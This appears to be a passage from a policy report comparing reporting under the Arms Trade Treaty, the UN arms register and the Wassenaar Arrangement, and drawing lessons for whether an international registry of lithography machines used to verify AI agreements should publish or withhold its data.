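UNODA also estimates that the register captures around 90% of the volume of the global arms trade, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. That may hold over several years, but it can be badly wrong for a single year. Stohl and Bramlett's list of states that had reported on 2024 by 5 October 2025 does not include the United States, France or Russia, which together account for more than half of the world's exports of major arms. Some of their sales would still appear in the buyers' import figures, and the three states may have reported since.

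The register does reach some countries outside the treaty. Six of them had reported on 2024 by that date: Belarus, Israel, Kuwait, Thailand, Türkiye and Ukraine. Israel and Türkiye are substantial arms exporters, and Ukraine reported while at war. But these six are fewer than one in ten of the about 80 UN members outside the treaty, while more than half of the treaty's members had reported to the register.

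### Small arms, and the 2025 expert group

The treaty's clearest advantage over the register is in small arms. In the treaty's first round, 58 states reported on them, compared with 23 for the register. Costa and Holtom count 77 states that reported under the treaty for 2024, 39 of which let the UN use their reports. Those 39 alone would give the register many more sources on small arms than it had for 2015.

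The treaty figures in this comparison are too high, because both 58 and 77 match the total number of treaty reports filed for those years, including confidential and nil reports. The public reports on 2024 suggest that the overcount is small. Of the 50 that Stohl and Bramlett read, 45 listed some small arms, four were nil reports, and one, from Chile, listed only major weapons.

Groups of government experts review the register every three years, and their reviews have given small arms a larger place in it. The 2019 group recommended "seven plus one", which puts small arms alongside the seven heavy weapons categories without making them a full eighth category. The latest group had 19 experts, first met in New York in December 2024, and issued its report, UN document A/80/121, in July 2025.

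The group recommends that governments name the designation, model or type of heavy weapons as well as small arms. This would make mirror comparisons easier, because two entries that agree on the model and the number are more likely to describe the same sale than two that agree only on the category "armoured vehicles".

The recommendation binds nobody, but Costa and Holtom suggest that the treaty's members update their own guidance to match.

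### Treaty reports in the register

The 2021 revision of the treaty's reporting form added a box that governments can tick to let UNODA reuse their figures. The treaty's Secretariat sends the ticked reports to UNODA in batches with a formal letter, which can take a while. Malta ticked the box on its 2024 report, but Stohl and Bramlett found no entry for Malta in the register in early October 2025.

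About half of the treaty's reporters now use the box. The share has risen every year, from 39% for 2021 to 59% for 2025, but the number of reports passed on has been 41 for each of the last three years. The recent rise is therefore entirely due to fewer treaty reports having arrived for the newer years, and it may shrink or disappear as late reports come in.

Governments that publish their treaty reports are far more likely than those that don't to tick the box allowing a report to be passed to the register. By October 2025, 36 of the 50 public reports on 2024 (72%) had the box ticked. By August 2026, 41 reports had been passed on, so at most five of the 24 confidential reports were among them, unless a government changed its answer. Most of what the register receives this way is therefore already public on the treaty's website.

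The box has still helped the register. The expert group found that the treaty's Secretariat had supplied "a sizeable proportion" of the register's reports on 2021 to 2023, and that treaty reports had affected reporting levels in regions that reported little in the 2010s, particularly Africa and Latin America and the Caribbean. The number of reports to the register jumped with those on 2021, the first to which the box applied. But UNODA was also increasing its outreach and training in the same period, so the box may not explain the whole increase.

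If every treaty report passed on to the register became an entry there, treaty reports would make up 41 of its 72 entries for 2025, or 57%. The register probably depends on the treaty less than this suggests, because some of these governments would have reported to the register anyway.

### The confidential exchange

The Wassenaar Arrangement, established in 1996, replaced COCOM, the Cold War committee through which Western governments restricted exports to the Soviet bloc. Unlike COCOM's members, Wassenaar's cannot veto one another's exports, according to the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington. Wassenaar's members include Russia, Ukraine, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands, but not China.

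Wassenaar's members agree on two control lists, one of munitions and one of *dual-use* goods, which are civilian products with military uses. Each government applies the lists through its own laws and at its own discretion. The dual-use list covers lithography equipment for making advanced chips. In 2024 the members clarified an entry on coated substrates, which are used in chipmaking.

The members share information of several sorts:

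- *Arms deliveries.* Every six months, members notify one another of the conventional arms they delivered to non-members. The Wassenaar Arrangement refers to seven categories derived from the UN register, while the Arms Control Association counts eight.
- *Dual-use goods.* Slides by the Wassenaar Arrangement describe six-monthly reports on certain transfers to non-members and on licences refused to them, and voluntary reports on other decisions.
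- *General concerns.* Governments discuss risks in particular regions, such as suspicious purchases or signs of diversion.

Governments exchange this information over a secure electronic network. The contents list of the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) has an appendix on "indicative content" for dual-use notifications, so governments seem to have some latitude over what they include in them.

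The exchange is designed to cover only deliveries to non-members, which leaves a large gap. Ukraine is a member, so the six-monthly notifications leave out weapons that other members send there, the transfers that several treaty members have been least willing to describe in public. Similarly, the exchange would not cover a Dutch lithography machine sold to South Korea or the United States, which are both members, but it could cover one sold to China or Taiwan.

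Outsiders can read the control lists in full and follow the yearly changes to them, but they learn almost nothing about the exchange. UNODA's yearbook reports that in 2024 the members continued to exchange information on transfers and on risky flows to conflict areas, but it does not give the number of notifications or how many members sent them. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate a reporting rate or an on-time rate, or tell whether a few governments do most of the reporting. The Arms Trade Treaty is more open even about its confidential reports, since anyone can see which governments have filed.

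Wassenaar's secretariat nonetheless lists "promoting transparency" among the group's aims in its chapter of the WTO's *International export regulations and controls*. The secretariat means transparency between governments, whereas UNODA uses the word for a register that anyone can read.

There is also some doubt about how firm the members' commitment is. The Arms Control Association calls the exchanges voluntary, while the Wassenaar Arrangement's website refers to "requirements". Both descriptions are reasonable, because the members have made a political promise that no court can enforce. A member can still make that promise binding in domestic law. In the United States, BIS, which licenses dual-use exports for the Commerce Department, has special reporting rules for exports of the arms covered by the exchange.

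The United States sends arms data to Wassenaar's members in confidence every six months. According to the same American rules, it also reports similar, though not identical, information to the UN's public register every year. For governments that do both, much of the confidential arms data should eventually have a public counterpart. The UN register covers only weapons, so outsiders know least about the exchange's data on dual-use goods, which include chipmaking equipment.

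### The same governments under two sets of rules

Simple totals are a poor guide to the effect of publicity, since the treaty and the register cover different groups of countries. It is fairer to look only at the treaty's members and ask which of them reported to each body on the same year. Stohl and Bramlett's lists allow this for 2024, as of 5 October 2025:

| Treaty report on 2024 | Governments | Also reported to the UN register |
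|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 | 47 (94%) |
| Confidential | 22 | 10 (45%) |
| None | 44 | 5 (11%) |

The last row includes three new members that did not yet owe a report.

The five states in that row are Estonia, Lebanon, Moldova, San Marino and Suriname. They reported voluntarily to the public register while a report they legally owed under the treaty was missing. Neither secrecy nor a complete lack of data can explain this, so probably an official is responsible for filling in the register's form but nobody is responsible for the treaty report.

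Of the 22 states that reported confidentially, ten were already publishing figures for the same year, so they would probably have filed even if the treaty had required publication. The other 12 might not have. In the worst case on these assumptions, none of the 12 would have filed, leaving member states with 60 reports instead of 72 and lowering the reporting rate at that date from 64% to 53%. All 60 reports would have been public, ten more than were actually published.

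The count of 12 is probably too high, because a government may have skipped the register for reasons unrelated to secrecy. The State of Palestine, one of the 12, does not report to the register because it is only a UN observer. Malta, Montenegro and Slovenia published their treaty reports but had no entry in the register, so some absences must come from habit or delay.

However, a government that reports publicly to the register may not be willing to publish everything in its treaty report. China's register report on 2024 covers only its exports of major weapons. Its treaty report may contain more, and China might have submitted a less detailed one if it had to be public. This is less of a concern for most of the other nine. Eight of them included small arms in their register reports, so hiding small arms does not seem to be their general reason for restricting the treaty report.

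A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the treaty would have the same members if publication were compulsory. If China, which joined in 2020, would have stayed out of such a treaty, then requiring publication would also have meant losing China's other commitments under the treaty, such as refusing certain sales. The reporting figures cannot show how many governments joined only because they could restrict their reports.

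### Why no single factor can be isolated

The three arrangements differ in almost everything that might affect whether governments report:

| | Arms Trade Treaty | UN register | Wassenaar Arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Legally binding | Voluntary | Political commitment |
| Who reports | 118 States Parties | Any UN member | About 40 states |
| Subject | Arms exports and imports | Arms exports and imports, with optional data on holdings and home production | Arms and dual-use goods going to non-members |
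| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Every six months for the main notifications |
| Who can read it | Everyone, unless the government objects | Everyone | Members |
| Latest participation | 70 of 115 due for 2025 | 72 of 193 for 2025 | Unknown to outsiders |

A government that reports to the treaty but not to the register might do so because the treaty lets it report in confidence, but it might equally be responding to the legal duty or to the Secretariat's reminders. Comparing only treaty members removes the difference in membership but not these other differences. The two sets of reports are also no longer independent, since many register entries are treaty reports that the Secretariat has passed on.

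The register's own history offers slightly better evidence. Its reports have always been public, yet participation passed 100 a year, fell, and then partly recovered. Publicity by itself therefore cannot explain the fall or the recovery, though it could have contributed to the fall if governments became more nervous about the same degree of openness. The recovery came with a tick-box and more outreach, which suggests that convenience matters at least as much as publicity.

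Wassenaar adds little evidence on participation, because outsiders cannot measure it. Even if every member reported on time, confidentiality might not be the cause, since the group is small, its members had to meet criteria to join, and most have large licensing offices. Readers also cannot infer from arms reporting how governments would treat data on chipmaking machines, which belong mostly to private companies with commercial secrets.

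The most useful comparison would be a global arrangement that legally requires states to report and requires the reports to be published, but none of these three fits that description. The nearest case is the European Union's public report on arms exports, for which all 27 members supplied their licence values for 2024, as EU rules require. But the EU has courts, a shared budget and long practice in collecting statistics from its members, so its complete reporting may be a poor guide to what a worldwide body could expect.

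## Should a registry of chipmaking machines publish its data or keep it with a secretariat?

The best design would publish totals and the names of those who have filed, and keep records of individual machines with a secretariat that can question what it receives. The Arms Trade Treaty's record supports parts of this design. The rest of the case depends on how the machines differ from weapons and on the fact that one Dutch company, ASML, makes most of them.

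### The proposals

Researchers studying how states could verify an agreement to limit AI have looked for things inspectors can count. The largest AI models need many thousands of specialised chips, and chipmakers can produce the most advanced chips only with a few kinds of machine. A government that knew where all those machines were would have a good idea of who could make the chips.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a registry in which owners would record their AI chips and the chips' locations with a central regulator. Every sale would require an update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes similar tracking for chipmaking equipment, in three tiers. The top tier includes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Companies would tag parts with barcodes or radio chips, and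 auditors and inspectors would check the records against the equipment they found. A company with undeclared transfers could lose access to further equipment. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds ways to detect undeclared activity, such as watching for the construction of new chip factories.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty whose members would monitor EUV machines, a key input to AI chips, and could sell chipmaking equipment only to one another. The draft restricts the machines more tightly than the chips because AI chips last a few years, while a country that joined, built up its fabs and then left could keep making chips for much longer.

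A registry of lithography machines would apply the chip registry's rules to the machines that make the chips. No international registry of either kind exists yet. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reviews ways to verify and enforce AI agreements through hardware, but it assesses only technical feasibility. It sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which matter most in deciding whether to publish the data.

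Each registry entry would give the machine's model and serial number, the company that holds it, its site, whether it is operating, and any change of owner or location. An arms report doesn't cover most of this. The nearest equivalent is a line such as the Dutch one for 52 armoured vehicles sent to Jordan, which doesn't identify individual vehicles.

A dispute in June 2026 shows how such records might be useful. Bloomberg reported that Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had raised concerns that an EUV machine may have reached China in breach of export controls. ASML replied that it had never shipped one there, according to Shah, Dey and Peverieri in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*. When members of the Dutch parliament asked about the company's statement, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered that the cabinet does not discuss individual companies in public.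 ASML's denial covers only its own shipments, and a machine could in principle reach China through a later owner. A registry could have settled the matter by letting someone compare the list of every EUV machine ever built with the list of those that holders had declared, and ask to see any that were missing.

### How the machines differ from weapons

Hundreds of companies make weapons, but very few make advanced lithography machines. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, according to *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, If Anyone Builds It's notes to the draft treaty. ASML also dominates the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technology. The most capable DUV machines, called immersion machines, print through a thin layer of water to get finer patterns.

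*China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze* (Sterling, Reuters, July 2026) reports that ASML shipped 131 immersion DUV machines in 2025. ASML's older competitors are Nikon and Canon of Japan. A new one, the Chinese state-owned company Shanghai Aishengna, reportedly plans to make five immersion machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027.

A registry that covered only EUV machines would be easy to run but would leave out most of the problem. China would have nothing to declare, unless it had to list the EUV prototype it has reportedly built. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) describes how Chinese chipmakers, led by SMIC, are acquiring older immersion machines and using them for work that would normally need more advanced ones. The registry would therefore also need to cover immersion DUV machines.

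Even then, the list would be short. ASML's machines may last up to 30 years if the company keeps servicing them, according to CNAS (2025), a security think tank in Washington. If ASML kept shipping 131 immersion machines a year and all of them lasted 30 years, the world's stock would level off at 3,930. This is a rough guide, since shipments vary and many machines will go out of use earlier. By comparison, the ATT Monitor counted 500,000 exports of major weapons in the public arms reports for 2024.

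Lithography machines also stay where they are, because a chipmaker cannot use them outside a fab, whereas soldiers carry rifles across borders. Most AI chips come from versions of one production process that probably runs in only two or three plants, according to the notes to the draft treaty. An inspector could visit all of those plants in a few weeks.

CNAS reports that only ASML can maintain its immersion machines, which need maintenance about every six months. ASML therefore has a reason to check on each machine about twice a year after selling it, which no arms manufacturer does for a rifle.

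Late filing would do less damage to a machine registry than to arms trade reporting, because an arms report covers one year's trade, while a registry would list the machines that exist. If a government never reports its 2019 arms imports, nobody may ever be able to reconstruct them, but if a chipmaker misses one registry update, last year's entry is still there and probably still correct. The registry's entries could become outdated, though, for example if nobody reports that a machine has been scrapped.

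Export licences would be a poor basis for the registry. Under EU rules, nearly all dual-use goods need a licence only when they leave the EU, so a machine that ASML delivers to a fab in Ireland or Germany normally needs none. A Chinese machine sold to a Chinese fab doesn't cross a border. The registry would have to start from what the makers build.

### Which of the treaty's lessons carry over

A registry of chipmaking machines should mostly avoid the treaty's worst reporting problem, which is states that never file. None of the 23 states that had never filed an arms report by October 2025 is a major chipmaking country, and large chipmakers can afford staff to file reports.

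Matching the seller's report of a sale with the buyer's should also be much easier than it is for arms. With 68% of states filing, the simple calculation for arms gave both reports for only 46% of trades. If ASML filed for every machine it has sold, and 68% of the companies that hold machines also filed, the registry would have both reports for 68% of ASML's machines and at least one for all of them.

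Checking a maker's declarations against a holder's works only if the two have different interests. A Dutch maker and a Chinese holder are fairly independent, but one government could tell both Shanghai Aishengna and its Chinese customers what to declare. If the company meets its plans, there will be 25 machines with a Chinese maker and a Chinese holder by the end of 2027, and their share will grow if the export controls continue.

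A registry of chipmaking machines could easily inherit three of the treaty's weaknesses, which have little to do with rifles or small states. Governments decide for themselves what to keep confidential, their reports mix licences with deliveries, and no one is responsible for checking exporters' reports against importers'.

### How the chipmaking states report on arms

The states that would matter most to a registry have very different habits in reporting arms. The table uses the reports on 2024 that Stohl and Bramlett examined:

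| State | Role in chipmaking | Arms report on 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Home of ASML | Public and on time; some details withheld |
| Japan | Home of Nikon and Canon | Public and on time; no withholding declared |
| South Korea | Major chipmaker | Public but late; some details withheld |
| Germany | Supplies optics for ASML's machines | Public but late; no withholding declared |
| China | Major chipmaker, new maker of immersion machines | Confidential and on time, like all its earlier reports |
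| United States | Major chipmaker, supplies lasers and other equipment | None; outside the treaty |
| Taiwan | Makes most of the world's advanced logic chips | None; outside the treaty |

The two absences would hurt a chip registry far more than they hurt the treaty. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. Most governments do not recognise Taiwan as a state, so a registry open only to states would probably leave out the most important fabs. It could avoid this by accepting declarations from companies, or by letting Taiwan join as a customs territory, as the World Trade Organization does.

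China has never made any of its Arms Trade Treaty reports public, but it does publish its exports of major weapons through the UN register. It seems willing to release limited figures of its choosing while sharing more with a closed group. That is some reason to think it might accept a registry with public totals and confidential details.

However, a government's arms reports do not reliably predict how it will treat its chip industry, and the best evidence of this comes from the Netherlands.

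### What the Dutch publish about ASML

The Dutch government considers the Netherlands one of the countries most open about arms exports. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' annual report to parliament, *Het Nederlandse exportcontrolebeleid in 2024*, cites the country's fourth place in the Small Arms Survey's transparency barometer. In January 2025, Reuters reported that the government had been leaving most of ASML's sales to China out of its published figures on dual-use exports since September 2023.

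The foreign ministry confirmed this to Reuters, and official documents support it. EUV machines are on the EU's common list of dual-use goods, for which governments must disclose the licences they grant. In September 2023 the Netherlands also began to require licences for ASML's better DUV machines, but through a national rule. In its account to parliament, the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs confirms that this rule has no reporting duty like the EU's. The account ranks China sixth among destinations for Dutch dual-use exports, with €250 million in 2024. ASML reported more than $7 billion of sales to China that year.

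Some of ASML's sales to China needed no licence, so the omission doesn't explain the whole gap. Reuters allowed for this and calculated that China would have ranked first instead of sixth in 2023 if the figures had included all of ASML's dual-use sales.

The ministry told Reuters that the data "would be easily traced back to specific companies". This is a serious argument because the usual protection, publishing only totals, doesn't work for a company with hardly any competitors. Totals protect an arms manufacturer by combining its sales with those of other manufacturers.

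A later statement by the ministry is hard to reconcile with the Reuters report. In August 2025 the ministry told Nieuwsuur (2025), a Dutch current-affairs programme, that its monthly list of dual-use licences was complete, including for China. Perhaps it meant that the list was complete for goods under EU control, or perhaps it had started to add other goods. The low figure for China in 2024 suggests that it had not started adding them by the end of that year.

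The ministry also told Nieuwsuur that it had granted 740 dual-use licences for China in five years, but this total includes Hong Kong, Macau and Taiwan. For chipmaking equipment, readers would mainly want separate figures for China and Taiwan.

Publishing every licence would still not show where the machines are. The Netherlands issued dual-use licences worth €34.3 billion in 2024, of which €32.8 billion was in global licences. These can cover many shipments to several countries, so the ministry cannot divide their value by destination. Its figures for actual exports to the ten largest destinations total only €13.4 billion, 83% of which went to South Korea, the United States and Taiwan. Licences are therefore a poor guide to deliveries, as they are in the arms reports.

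The EU's figures have the same gap. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the dual-use exports that member states authorised in 2024 at €77.6 billion, up from €71 billion a year earlier, according to the Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026). The Commission breaks down individual and general licences by type of item, and equipment for making and testing semiconductors accounts for 9% of their value, or about €3 billion. It gives no such breakdown for global licences, which make up 47% of the total, or €36.5 billion.

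If the Dutch and EU figures count the same things, the Netherlands issued about 90% of that €36.5 billion, the part of the EU's statistics that readers cannot examine. Given where Dutch dual-use exports go, much of it is probably for ASML's machines, so it probably includes most of Europe's trade in lithography machines.

### The case for publishing

Publication would let people outside the registry check the entries. Analysts could compare a site's declared machines with satellite images of the building. A dealer in used equipment could look up a serial number before buying. Engineers who had worked at a fab might notice that a machine they remembered was missing.

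This would probably catch missing entries better than deliberately false ones, as comparisons of arms reports have done, but a registry of a few thousand objects should reveal when a machine is missing.

Publicity could also put pressure on those who file late. Under the treaty, anyone can see which states have not reported, but many still never do. Those states have little at stake and few people are watching. ASML, TSMC and Samsung answer to shareholders and journalists, so embarrassment might work better on them. Publishing who has filed would be enough to create this pressure, and the contents of the reports could stay confidential.

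The strongest reason to publish may be that secrecy makes the registry depend on one office. A secretariat can run short of money, give way to a powerful member, or fail to look at the data, and nobody else will know if only the secretariat can read the entries. A single confidential store would also attract hackers.

### The case for secrecy

A lithography machine can print only a limited number of wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) in a day. A rival that knew how many machines of each model a chipmaker had, and where, could estimate the output of each fab. Some of this is already public, since ASML publishes how many machines it ships and chipmakers announce new fabs. Publishing the registry would also show which customer has which machines, the information the Dutch ministry wanted to protect.

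Most large fabs are easy to find on a map, so publishing their addresses would do little harm. But a list of which buildings hold the best machines, and which of those machines are running, would help a saboteur or military planner choose targets. The risk is greater at some sites than others, and Taiwan has particular reason for concern because of the military threat from China.

The hardest objection to publication is that some states might refuse to join. If the Arms Trade Treaty had required states to publish their reports, up to 12 of the 22 that filed confidentially for 2024 might not have filed. The treaty would survive without them, but a chip registry without China or Taiwan would be of little use.

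Export controls make the problem worse. In April 2026 US lawmakers introduced the MATCH Act, which would ban selling immersion DUV machines to China and servicing machines already there (Techzine, *U.S. concerned about possible ASML EUV leak to China*). It was not yet law in late November, when the Dutch foreign trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). Sjoerdsma said the bill could leave ASML unable to do business in China at all.

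Under such a law, a published list of every immersion machine in China would also serve as a list of machines to cut off, so Chinese chipmakers would have good reason to stay out of the registry or leave machines off it. A service ban would also stop the visits by ASML's engineers, who are the best independent source on where the machines in China are. CNAS favours cutting off maintenance because it would badly degrade China's immersion machines within a year. That may be a good way to limit China's chip production, but it will make a later agreement with China harder to verify.

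However, a state that joins only because nobody will look at its entries doesn't contribute much. Nuclear and chemical inspectorates also keep most state declarations confidential, but they can send inspectors to check them. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines this model for AI.

### Field by field

The choice between publication and secrecy doesn't have to be the same for the whole entry. The fields differ a good deal in what publication would add and what it would harm:

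| Field | What publication would add to checking | What it would harm | Who could check it if held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Readers could see which sites can make advanced chips | Rivals learn what a fab can do | Secretariat, from the maker's list |
| Serial number | Dealers, shippers and former staff could trace a single machine | Very little by itself | Secretariat, by matching the maker's and holder's lists |
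| Holder | Readers could spot companies under sanctions | Reveals the maker's customers and their capacity | Maker and secretariat |
| Site | Analysts could compare entries with satellite images | Helps saboteurs and military planners | Maker's engineers, on service visits; inspectors, if there are any |
| Operating status | Little, since outsiders cannot see inside a fab | Reveals production problems and the most valuable targets | Maker's engineers; inspectors, if there are any |
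| Transfers | Readers could compare entries with customs data | Reveals deals before companies announce them | Seller, buyer and both governments |
| National total | Readers could compare it with makers' published shipments | Exposes a chipmaker that has a country almost to itself | Secretariat |

Operating status is the clearest case for secrecy, since publishing it would help attackers and hardly anyone else. It also goes out of date faster than any other field. A registry might omit it and record only whether a machine is installed, in storage or scrapped.

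A serial number reveals almost nothing by itself, but a dealer or customs officer needs it to identify a machine. The registry could offer a public lookup where someone enters a serial number and learns only whether the machine is registered, scrapped or reported missing. The holder's name and the site would stay confidential.

The maker appears in the last column more than anyone except the secretariat, so much of the checking would depend on ASML, which would be reporting on its own customers and might not want to upset them. A legal duty to declare would give customers little reason to blame ASML for reporting, and would make it easier for ASML to refuse a customer who asked it to leave something out.

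### Four designs

**A fully public registry** would have the simplest rules. Nobody would have to decide what to keep secret, so nobody could abuse that decision. It would attract the most outside readers, and it could work among countries that already trust one another, perhaps for EUV machines only. It would also cause all the harms listed in the table, and China would probably not join. The UN register shows that many governments will accept publicity when they can choose what to report, but a voluntary list with gaps would be little help in finding a missing machine.

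**A registry that only members can read** would resemble the confidential half of the arms treaty. There is little evidence that the treaty's members read one another's reports, but this may be a poor guide to a chip registry, because American officials would surely study the entries on China, and Chinese officials those on Taiwan. The main weakness of this design is that it would give sensitive details to the rival governments that holders fear most, while shutting out the researchers and journalists who do most of the checking of arms reports. Its advantage is that states wouldn't have to trust a secretariat, because their own analysts could examine the data.

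A registry that only the secretariat can read would protect companies and sites best and would probably attract the most members. Its usefulness would depend on the secretariat's powers. If these were as narrow as those of the Arms Trade Treaty's Secretariat, the registry would do little more than store data. If they included the power to question and inspect, it would be closer to the nuclear model. In either case, outsiders couldn't tell whether the registry was working, as is the case today with the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members do not disclose how many of them file reports.

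A layered registry would publish the number of machines by type and country, which companies and governments had filed and when, and how many discrepancies were unresolved. The secretariat would hold the records of individual machines, which the maker and holder would declare separately.

The public part would let people outside the secretariat make at least one check without seeing individual entries. ASML publishes how many immersion machines it ships each year. If the registry had existed in 2025 and had shown 125 new ASML immersion machines worldwide, against the company's figure of 131, anyone could have asked about the other six. There might be an innocent explanation, such as machines still in transit in December.

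The layered design has weaknesses too. The public would have to trust the secretariat's national totals, because it could check only the world total against ASML's figure. Taiwan's total would come close to revealing how many machines TSMC has, though the company might accept this if the count revealed nothing about individual fabs. Neither layer could catch Chinese-made machines that both maker and holder left out. Finding those would take inspections, satellite images or informants.

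The layered registry still seems the best of the four, if the secretariat can ask states about their entries and get answers. Without that power, publishing more seems better, because only outsiders would be checking the data. A state that wants its entries kept secret should therefore have to accept questions about them.

### What the treaty's record bears on

The treaty's record is relevant to three choices that the drafters of any registry would face. It cannot show which of the registry's fields to publish, since arms reports do not contain most of them, or whether China would join.

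The Arms Trade Treaty lets each government choose, by ticking a box, whether its annual report is published. Rewording the question seems to have mattered less than the habits that governments formed early. If a registry of chipmaking machines starts with a box marked "confidential", the governments that tick it at first will probably still be ticking it ten years later. It would be safer for the rules to specify, before the first filing, which fields are public.

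Another choice is who decides on exceptions to publication. Under the Arms Trade Treaty each government decides alone, and the overlap with the UN register suggests that these decisions do not always protect real secrets. In a machine registry, a company or government that wanted to withhold a normally public field could apply to a committee of members, give its reason in confidence and receive an exemption that expires after a few years. The registry could then publish the number of exemptions for each country.

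In the Dutch case, EUV licences fell under a disclosure duty and DUV licences did not, because EU rules covered EUV machines and Dutch rules covered DUV machines. Nobody had to argue that the DUV figures were more sensitive. A registry's publication rules should therefore apply to the machine itself, whichever law a country uses to control it.

The last choice is whether the secretariat may query an entry. Nobody has that job under the Arms Trade Treaty, so mismatches between reports stay unexplained. In a machine registry, the secretariat could compare the maker's and holder's lists after every filing, write to both about any difference and set a deadline for a reply. With a few thousand machines and a handful of makers, a small staff could do this. Members would need to write the power into the founding text, since the arms treaty's members could probably have added it later but never have.
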